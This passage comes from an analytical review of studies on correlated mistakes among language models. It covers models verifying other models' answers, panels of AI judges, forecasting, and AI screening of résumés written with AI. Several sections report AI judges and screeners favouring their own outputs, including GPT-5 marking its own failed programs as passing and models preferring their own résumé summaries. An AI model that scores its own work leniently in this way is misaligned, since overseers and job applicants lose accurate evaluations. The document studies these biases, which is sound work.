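The first term is the probability that two independent models are both right. The second is the probability that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. A κ (kappa) of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models with their accuracies would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. These invented examples use four options:

| Accuracy of each model | Chance agreement | Observed agreement | κ |
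|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 41.3% | 85% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 81.3% | 85% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 81.3% | 95% | 0.73 |

The first two pairs agree equally often, but the less accurate pair is far more alike, because much of its agreement must be on wrong answers. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of only its first choice, so two models that lean 51% towards different options do not count as completely opposed.

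Goel and colleagues used the measure to test whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Nine judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions. The researchers calculated similarity from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation between a judge's marks and the models' similarity to that judge averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects ability, since accurate models deserve high marks and also resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

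The largest Qwen 2.5 model, for example, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

The researchers call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But shared gaps in knowledge would produce the same result. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would also give. Researchers can't tell from the correlation which explanation is right, or even whether similarity raises the marks. To prove that it does, as the paper acknowledges, they would have to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem.

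Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Similarity was higher in the more accurate bands. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result, but the two findings are only partly independent because both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard. Both studies tested models from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, the much stronger models of late 2026 will share more of their remaining mistakes.

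### One model solves, another checks

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports the experiment closest to drafting and reviewing. One model, the solver, answered a problem. Another, the verifier, read the problem and the answer, reasoned about them in writing, and then judged the answer correct or incorrect. The nine problem sets ranged from Sudoku and school mathematics to graduate-level science, and all had answers the researchers could check. The main comparison used 21 models that had been trained further to follow instructions or reason.

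The researchers measured the benefit of checking as a gain:

gain = share of approved answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the benefits office, the gain from review would be 8.8 points with an independent reviewer and 4.0 points with one whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the drafter's.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, and better solvers gained no more from this than weaker ones. Answers improved a little more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. The false-acceptance rate, which is the office's miss rate, partly explains this. Better solvers accepted more of their own and their relatives' wrong answers than weaker solvers did, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Even across families, a verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer when its own solutions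 usually resembled the solver's.

Later training widened the gap by making the Qwen models better at solving problems and checking other families' answers, while also making them accept more of their own mistakes. The researchers suggest that newer models may already check their work as they solve problems. They found phrases such as "let me check" or "wait" in 96% of the solutions from Qwen 3, against 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. If a model has already removed the errors it can recognise, asking it to check again will achieve little.

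*Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning* reports that when one model wrote both the solution to a maths problem and the tests for checking it, the false-acceptance rate was 13.8% overall, 1.4% on the easiest problems and 30.8% on the hardest. An office that tested its reviewer only on routine claims could therefore greatly underestimate how often it accepts errors.

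*When Does Verification Pay Off?* may understate the benefit of a reviewer from a different family, because many of the models it treats as unrelated have a common ancestor. It counts Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and a group of DeepSeek models as separate families, but the DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further. Under the broader definition of a family, which includes all models with a common ancestor, 17 of the 21 models are related, and about 58% of the study's cross-family pairings join two of those 17.

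The other problem has the opposite effect. The gain from review can't exceed the solver's error rate, so a model that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, while one that is right 60% of the time can gain up to 40. When a strong model checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker and have more room to improve. False-acceptance rates have no such ceiling and show a similar pattern, which makes the finding more credible, but a strong model's few mistakes may also be harder to spot. A fairer comparison would give the same wrong answers to a reviewer from the solver's family and to an equally capable reviewer from another family.

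A reviewer's capability matters, as well as its difference from the drafter. *The Self-Verification Cliff* tested the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash by having a model write eight answers to each of 86 competition maths problems and a verifier choose one. Compared with the model choosing among its own answers, a stronger verifier from the other family scored 3.5 percentage points higher, and a weaker one scored 2.3 points lower. These differences amount to only three problems and two problems respectively, so they are weak evidence for the common-sense view that a more capable reviewer does better.

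How much a check helps also depends on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found larger gains on logic and mathematics than on factual questions. Completing a Sudoku requires a search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers. Checking a fact usually takes the same knowledge as supplying it. Much institutional work, such as applying the right income threshold to a claim, is probably closer to answering factual questions.

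### Three companies' forecasts

Exam questions are an artificial test, and models may have seen them in training. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used forecasts of real events instead. He gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and asked for the probability of a "yes". He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had a correlation of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

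Spiro describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise" and cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. This is too strong a reading of the numbers, because the same outcome goes into both errors. Imagine two forecasters who pick every probability at random between 0 and 1, without consulting each other or reading the question. If half the events happen, the correlation between their errors will be 0.75:

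outcome variance / (outcome variance + forecast variance) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Zero is therefore the wrong baseline for these correlations, and the human figures are comparable only if they were calculated the same way on similar questions.

The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Combining them would have helped only modestly. Spiro's reported scores, biases and correlations imply that the average of the three forecasts would have had a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for Claude alone and 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd.

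Some of the events happened before the models finished training, so the models might have remembered the outcomes. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and more than 95% confident. Removing the flagged questions (27.1%) left 414, with an average correlation of 0.78, almost the same as before. The filter misses questions whose answers only one or two models had seen, and it may discard questions that were merely easy.

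Spiro also tested whether people had started to inherit the models' errors. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the crowd's forecast before the launch with its forecast from February 2023 onwards. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts. But both the crowd and the models might have been moving towards the truth, so he estimated the two influences together:

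change in crowd forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (model forecast − earlier forecast)

The model effect, β₂, was 0.023 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.073), so there was no clear sign that the models influenced human forecasters. But with 179 questions, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The model forecasts also came from later systems than the one people could use in early 2023. Metaculus forecasters did much better than the models and may be among the people least likely to copy them.

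Even before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors across five subject areas followed a pattern similar to the models', with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the influence ran from people to models, which learned human biases from their training text. Five data points are too few to establish this, but if he is right, a human reviewer will not always be independent of an AI drafter either.

### How much agreement is too much?

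Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related algorithms. Some researchers infer it from models agreeing more than normal, so they must first decide how much agreement is normal. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this judgment depends heavily on the researcher's choices. Their objection carries some weight because Nikhil Garg also worked on Kim and colleagues' study.

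One of these choices is the baseline, the number of shared errors expected by chance. If the baseline accounts only for each system's error rate, the office's drafter and reviewer appear to share too many errors, because both struggle with the difficult claims. Accounting for the difficulty of each claim as well removes the excess, but the reviewer still approves the same wrong decisions.

Jo and colleagues applied this idea to the two leaderboards, using a method from educational testing called item response theory:

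P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ (theta) is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ (phi) turns the result into a probability. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item to account for tempting wrong options as well as hard questions. Models looked highly correlated when the researchers left out dᵢ, as in the earlier studies, but including it shrank the correlations greatly and made some slightly negative.

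This seems to contradict Goel and colleagues, who concluded that difficulty was not an important explanation because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But their check was much weaker than estimating the difficulty of every option.

The result also depends on which models are included. These questions have no independent measure of difficulty, so the method infers it from the models' failures. When the data contained only OpenAI models, the method treated mistakes peculiar to that company as signs that a question was hard, and the correlations between OpenAI's models almost vanished. The correlations returned as the researchers added models from other companies. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of shared errors. They therefore leave open whether the HELM models have little in common beyond facing the same questions,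 or are so alike that the method can't detect the similarity.

The objection seriously weakens any claim that models from different companies agree "too much", including the comparison between 60% and a third, because some wrong options would attract almost anyone. It has much less effect on the finding that models from the same company share more mistakes than models from different companies, since the correlations between OpenAI models reappeared once there were enough other models for comparison, even with difficulty included.

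The objection also doesn't affect a direct count of missed errors. If one reviewer approves 40 of a drafter's 100 known mistakes and another approves 25 of the same 100, the second is better at catching those mistakes, and that conclusion doesn't require a theory of normal agreement. To find out whether belonging to the drafter's model family explains the gap, the office would also have to give both reviewers another drafter's mistakes, because the second reviewer may simply be better at reviewing in general.

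The choice of baseline can also hide the cases that matter most to an institution. If every model gets a claim wrong that a trained caseworker finds easy, the method will class the claim as difficult, although for the office it is a blind spot that the models share.

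## A panel of nine AI judges

An organisation that doesn't trust one AI reviewer can ask several and follow the majority. People who build such panels often mix models from different companies, hoping that when one model makes a mistake, the others will outvote it. How well this works depends on how often the judges err on the same cases.

The case for majorities goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a compact modern proof. Each voter chooses between two answers and is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. With three voters, the majority's accuracy is 3p² − 2p³. If each voter is right 70% of the time,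 the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters and 90.1% with nine.

Correlated errors limit how much adding judges can improve accuracy. Suppose that in 40% of cases all the judges rely on the same fact, which they may recall wrongly, so they are right or wrong together. In the other 60% they err independently. Each judge is right 70% of the time in both kinds of case, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.4. A majority of nine is right in 70% of the first kind and 90.1% of the second, which is 82.1% overall (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 90.1%). Even a thousand judges can't exceed 88% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 100%).

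The majority's accuracy depends on how often three or more judges fail together, as well as on the correlation between pairs. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) assumes that the chance of a correct vote varies continuously from case to case, and proves that the accuracy of a three-judge majority then falls steadily from 3p² − 2p³ to p, the accuracy of a single judge, as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. In the paper's data, trading signals from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models, the correlation was 0.96. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as one model alone, whereas independent errors would have made it right 64.9% of the time.

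### Nine models and 100 people

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The judges answered language puzzles from three collections. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each item already had answers from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct.

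Kohli drew 1,000 items from each collection, split equally among those on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges had to choose between two responses, one of which was already known to be better.

| Test | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
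| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The effective number of votes is how many fully independent judges would carry as much information as the panel. The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it in 1965 for samples of people who resemble one another. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is larger:

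(v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Setting this equal to v/m, the variance for m independent judges, gives:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's ρ is the phi coefficient averaged over all 36 pairs of judges. For yes-or-no errors, the phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation. Nine judges are worth exactly two votes when 1 + 8ρ equals 4.5, which makes ρ about 0.44, the correlation Kohli found on RewardBench. The correlation was lower on the three language collections, so the "two" in the paper's title slightly understates the panel's worth.

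As n grows, m rises toward a limit of 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 votes at a correlation of 0.44. At that correlation, three judges are worth 1.6 votes, nine are worth 2.0 and a hundred are worth 2.2. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) came close to testing this by using 32 models on the same three collections. By this measure, the judges were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

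The formula for effective votes compares the variance of average errors. It does not predict how accurate a majority will be, nor does it mean that two of the nine judges could replace the panel. The count also depends on what is measured. When Li, Yu and Li measured how closely the judges' votes matched the full spread of human answers, instead of only the most common one, the same 32 judges were equivalent to 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people. When they measured the variety of the judges' deviations from the human answers, the figure was 4.2 to 6.5.

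### Unanimous and wrong

Kohli's experiment had no drafter, but the results on MNLI show roughly what would happen if one of the nine models wrote the answers and the other eight checked them against their own. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 items. On another 29, all nine gave the same wrong answer.

Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the nine judges, made 282 errors and gave 718 correct answers. If it were the drafter and an office required approval from all eight other judges, 29 of the errors, about a tenth, would still get through. The office would also hold up 428 of the correct answers, because at least one reviewer disagreed with each. Of the approved answers, 9.1% would be wrong. Kohli calculates that if the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

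Some of these errors are debatable. All nine judges missed 51 items, including those where they gave different wrong answers, and 36 of these came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of them, fewer than half of the 100 people had chosen the supposedly correct answer. Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

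The predicted accuracies in the table are less certain than the counts. To calculate them, Kohli simulated judges who kept their individual error patterns but voted independently, with separate error rates for items of low, medium and high human disagreement. An item that is clear to people but confusing to every model therefore counts as evidence of dependence. Jo and colleagues would object that accounting for difficulty more finely could shrink the gap, though the 29 unanimous mistakes would remain.

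Rewording the question, reversing the order of the possible answers or adding randomness to the judges' output hardly helped, leaving the panel at between 2.15 and 2.18 votes on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced this to 1.94 votes, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Changing how the votes were combined also helped little. Weighting the judges by their accuracy or estimating their error patterns closed at most 11% of the gap to the independent prediction. A method that also used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

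### Better judges can be worth fewer votes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models from three rival companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses from a later version of RewardBench. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent votes. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten much weaker judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an error correlation of about 0.2 and were together worth 3.75 independent votes on the same pairs.

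This fits the finding that accurate models share more of their remaining mistakes. But the estimate for the strong judges is rough. At 92% accuracy, each made only about 32 errors, so a few wrong labels in the answer key could account for much of the overlap.

The same study shows why an office shouldn't choose a panel only by its number of effective votes. Combining six strong judges with five weak ones raised that number to 3.83, but the panel was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%.

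Correlated votes can also mislead an organisation that uses a panel to compare two drafting systems. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but these are not 1,000 independent observations. In one subject area, 28% of such comparisons showed a statistically significant difference when the researchers treated every vote as separate evidence, but not when they treated each pair of responses as one observation.

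### What a mixed panel still gains

The best-known argument for panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries*, by Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Cohere. They compared GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges marked answers to factual questions against a correct answer. Agreement with human markers was measured by kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. On three sets of questions, the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, while GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830.

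GPT-4 did unusually badly on the first set, and telling it not to "overthink" raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. Haiku alone beat the panel on the third set. But the panel came first or second every time, without anyone having to know in advance which judge would do best.

Kohli's results still show that advantage. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random would average. Kohli identified the best judge from the answers to the same items, so the comparison with that judge relies on hindsight. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found the same instability in judging summaries, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best judge of whether a summary stuck to its source and one of the worst at judging whether it was complete.

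A panel can also be more accurate than its best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models from different companies, each with three prompts, as 21 judges to check 12,726 labels that Amazon's AI pipeline had attached to product descriptions. The 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet their majority was more accurate than any single judge. Mixing companies helped more than mixing prompts. Three model families with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

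This experiment also gives a rough estimate of a panel's miss rate. Experts examined the 1,416 labels on which the majority disagreed with the pipeline, and 946 of the pipeline's labels were wrong. An audit of 400 of the other labels implies that the panel approved about 270 more errors. The panel therefore missed around 270 of some 1,210 errors, or 22%, though this estimate rests on only 12 mistakes found in the audit. None of the 100 unanimous approvals in the audit was wrong, a much better record than in Kohli's study. Checking whether a description mentions a silver finish is easier than interpreting an ambiguous sentence, and the evidence is on the page.

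Panels are most clearly useful against favouritism, because one judge's bias towards its own family has less influence when the others don't share it. If an office averages the scores of three judges and only one belongs to the drafter's family, a 6.7-point lift from that judge raises the average by 2.2 points.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports a more extreme case. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program as when an unrelated model had. A majority vote of five judges from different families, including GPT-5, cut the ratio to 4.2. Some of the remaining gap may not have been favouritism, since stronger models' mistakes were generally harder to spot. The five judges also tended to wrongly pass the same tests, even ones that every program had failed.

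### Choosing judges by how they write

Company names were again a poor guide to which judges made similar errors in Kohli's panel. Judges from the same family had an average error correlation about 0.05 higher than judges from different families, but only two pairs shared a family. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.16 with those of Llama 4 Scout. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's value fell from 2.18 votes to 1.93.

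In September 2026, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, proposed choosing models by how they write. They collected about 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well the models' answers compressed together. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting its repeated patterns. If two texts share patterns, a file containing both will be little bigger than a file containing one:

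distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / larger of C(x) and C(y)

Here C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined together. Text length and how often a model uses certain characters also affect this distance, so the researchers repeated the calculation with each text's bytes shuffled and removed the part predictable from the shuffled versions. The remainder reflects how the models put their text together. The calculation needs no answer key and no access to the models' internals.

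They then gave the models ten sets of questions with known answers. Pairs of models that wrote less alike were less likely to choose the same wrong answer, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their open-ended answers. The association was modest. The average partial correlation was −0.216, so differences in writing accounted for about 5% of the remaining variation in how pairs ranked on shared errors. The correlation was negative on all ten sets but clearly different from zero on only four, and it was about half as strong when the researchers used better measures of meaning.

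The effect on panels was large enough to matter. Tieman and Markou ranked every possible panel of five models by how varied their writing was and compared the top 200 with other panels of similar ability. Under majority voting, the top 200 gave 11.4 wrong answers and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 and 71.6 for the others. The 38 models came from 20 providers, so most of the comparison panels probably already mixed vendors, and the gain seems to be in addition to any benefit from vendor diversity. When four of the five models had to agree, the main difference was that the top 200 declined to answer more often, and the answers they gave were no more accurate.

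Li, Yu and Li reached a compatible result by measuring the judges' errors directly. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with models whose errors were less similar to the rest. Each replacement swapped a model that ranked in the top six individually for one that ranked 15th or lower. On all four datasets, the panel's errors became more varied and its accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. But they chose and scored the panels on the same items, so an office should expect a smaller gain on new cases.

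A dissimilar judge is only useful if it is also competent. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) finds that common diversity scores do not clearly separate useful differences in errors from differences in ability, and recommends checking any chosen panel against the best single model on fresh data. Tieman and Markou's models answered questions rather than reviewing drafts, so nobody yet knows whether a reviewer that writes differently from the drafter catches more of the drafter's mistakes.

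## Job applications written and screened by AI

In hiring, an applicant uses a model to write or polish a résumé, and an employer uses a model to decide which résumés a recruiter will read. Neither side usually knows which model the other has used, so both may use the same family by chance. The employer can't prevent this by choosing its own supplier carefully. If screening models favour writing from their own family, some applicants will lose interviews because they used a model from another family or no model at all.

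### Two summaries of the same person

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this on résumés that real job seekers wrote before language models were widely used. They kept the 2,245 that opened with a usable summary, the short paragraph (typically about 50 words) in which applicants describe themselves. They removed each summary and had nine models, from GPT-4o down to a Llama model with about a billion parameters, each write a replacement based on the rest of the résumé.

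Each model then acted as a screener. It saw two unlabeled summaries of the same person in random order, its own and the human original, and had to pick the stronger one.

The human summaries may simply have been worse, so the researchers controlled for quality in two ways. They fitted a regression that allowed for length, vocabulary, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 people compare samples of the summaries without knowing who wrote them. From the regression they calculated:

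preference = e^β/(1 + e^β) − 1/(1 + e^β)

Here β is the coefficient for the screener's own text. The first term is the chance that the screener picks its own summary over another of equal measured quality, and the second is the chance that it picks the other. For GPT-4o, β was 2.305, which gives 91% minus 9%, or 82%.

Six of the nine models had a preference between 67% and 82%. The other three, all small, had preferences of 28%, 12% and about zero. The human readers' verdicts didn't explain the gap either. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 consistently chose their own summaries even where people thought the human one was better. (The short conference version of the paper gave a range of 68% to 92%. The lower range comes from a later, fuller version.)

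One weakness is that the models had read the whole résumé, so they could mention a degree or a second language that the applicant had left out of the summary. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing any claims. GPT-4o's preference fell from 82% to 49%, and the range for the six models fell to between 47% and 69%. Some of the original preference therefore probably came from content, but more than half of each model's preference remained when the models were supposed to change only the wording.

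### Choosing between two models' résumés

These results don't show that a screener prefers its own writing to other AI writing. The human summary always competed with the screener's own, so a model that favored all AI text would have produced the same numbers. Telling the two apart requires a choice between two AI-written summaries, which Xu and colleagues tested with three models. The table gives the share of choices for the first model's summaries minus the share for the second's, before any control for quality.

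| Summaries compared | First model as screener | Second model as screener |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | +28 | +39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 | +69 | +7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | +45 | −2 |

If screeners didn't favor their own model's summaries, the two screeners in each row should give similar figures. In the first row, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries by a wider margin than DeepSeek itself did. The other two rows look more like self-preference, but Llama's figures are close to zero against both rivals. A screener that couldn't tell the summaries apart and always picked the first one, for example, would also have figures near zero.

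Controlling for quality didn't make the pattern clearer. In the regression, DeepSeek favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 over Llama's, while GPT-4o still preferred DeepSeek's. With human verdicts as the control, only Llama showed a significant preference for itself, of 13 points over GPT-4o. When the models only polished the applicants' own words, GPT-4o and Llama both preferred Llama's versions to GPT-4o's. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business fairly describes the bias against rival models as "smaller and less consistent" in *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026).

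Most of the 67% to 82% therefore seems to reflect the general preference for model-written text that earlier experiments found. The exact share is unknown because none of the pairs included both a human-written summary and one written by a model other than the screener.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a much more fully crossed design. Eleven models each wrote one cover letter for each of 500 candidates, with 50 candidates for each of ten real job advertisements. Nine of the models then scored every letter from 1 to 10, and they largely agreed on which models wrote well. When the screeners saw only the letter, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above a screener's average, and those of a small Llama model that runs on a laptop scored 0.53 points below it.

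When the screeners also saw the CV, the best writer's advantage shrank to 0.12 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash then had the largest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points. The other screeners also favored its letters, and subtracting their preference leaves only about 0.1 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no preference for its own letters. These effects are small compared with the gap of more than two points between stronger and weaker candidates judged on their CVs alone.

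### Simulated shortlists

To estimate how this preference could affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, five candidates entered the pool twice, once with their own summary and once with one written by the AI screener. The screener then shortlisted four of the ten entries. Without bias, an average of two would be human-written. Across three screeners and 30 runs per occupation, the screener's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than the human-written ones, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting. If those percentages are relative increases, AI-written summaries took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places.

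The screeners in the simulation saw no job advertisement or work history, which probably makes wording matter more than it would in practice. Half the pool used the screener's exact model and the other half used no AI. In a real pool, applicants use many different models, and as more of them use AI, there are fewer human-written résumés to beat. The simulation included no summaries by rival models, so it can't show whether an applicant needs the employer's model or whether any good model would do. Because each candidate competed against a copy of themselves, the results also don't show how often a weaker person displaces a stronger one.

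Pagan and colleagues did measure how many candidates lost shortlist places. They had each screener rank the 50 candidates for a job by CV alone and treated the top 25 as the shortlist. They then paired those 25 with letters by one model and the other 25 with letters by another, and ranked all 50 again by the screener's scores for CV and letter together. Even when the same model wrote every letter, about two of the 25 lost their places, because adding a letter changes the order of candidates near the cut-off. In the worst of the 110 pairings, where the stronger candidates used the small Llama model and the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, another 1.8 lost their places.

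The harm to those two people is real, and they would never learn its cause. But the letters also differed in quality. A few measurable features, especially how closely a letter matched the advertisement, explained almost as much of the variation in scores as which model wrote the letter. A recruiter might reasonably reward some of those features. The experiment also had no human-written letters, and none of the candidates had applied for the jobs.

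### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies based on the idea that models prefer their own text partly because they can recognise it. The first was an extra instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and judge only the content. The second was a majority vote between the screener and two small Llama models that had shown little or no self-preference.

| Screener | Original preference over human text | With the instruction | With the vote |
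|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote cut the preference by between 60% and 71%. The instruction cut it by nearly as much with Llama (62%), but by much less with GPT-4o (26%) and DeepSeek (17%). The paper's early claim of reductions of "over 60 percent" therefore fits the vote well, but fits the instruction only with Llama.

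The vote's success is less impressive than it looks, because the main screener's preference for its own summaries would be halved even if the two extra voters tossed coins. If the main screener picks its own summary with probability q, the majority picks it with probability 0.25 + 0.5q, which halves the excess over 50%. If the two coins tended to land the same way, they would outvote the main screener more often and reduce the preference further. The small models may have voted almost at random, since the measured features of the summaries explained almost none of their choices. Random votes would also halve the influence of the main screener's sound judgments. Xu and colleagues report how much bias the vote removed, but an employer would also need to know whether the panel still picked the better candidates.

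Neither remedy proves that recognition was the cause. The instruction mentions human and AI authorship, so it could weaken a general preference for AI writing even in a model that cannot recognize its own text. Both tests also compared the model's own text only with human text, so they don't show whether the remedies reduce a model's preference for its own text over that of rival models.

### When every employer uses the same screener

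Hiring errors can also be correlated when many employers use the same screener, regardless of who or what wrote the applications. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects normally has another chance elsewhere, but that chance may be very small if the next employer uses the same algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing a hiring algorithm can hurt employers too, even if the algorithm is more accurate than their own staff. In their model, two employers hire one person each from the same pool. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Each can use its own staff's ranking, which is independent of the other employer's, or a shared algorithm that gives both the same ranking.

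In an invented example, three applicants are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either employer, and the only possible mistake is ranking the best applicant last. Each employer's staff make this mistake 40% of the time, and the algorithm makes it 17% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person an employer hires.

| This employer uses | The other uses its own staff | The other uses the algorithm |
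|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | 6.70 | 6.59 |
| The algorithm | 7.74 | 6.65 |

Each employer does better by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both switch, and both end up with 6.65 when they could have had 6.70. The best applicant goes unhired only if both rankings are wrong. With separate staff, this happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). With the shared algorithm, both rankings are wrong whenever the algorithm is, which is 17% of the time.

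Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate the staff are, some more accurate algorithm will create this trap if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice, which makes an independent second opinion valuable. Second, whoever hires second must do better when the first employer used a less accurate ranking.

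The conditions hold in several standard models of ranking, but not all. In one common model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and with some kinds of error it can help. The losses can be small. In one of the paper's cases, employers lose about 4% of the total value of their hires, and in another, with three employers, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. In the invented example, the trap exists only when the algorithm's error rate is between 16% and about 18%. A better algorithm leaves both employers better off, and with a worse one, at least one employer would keep its staff.

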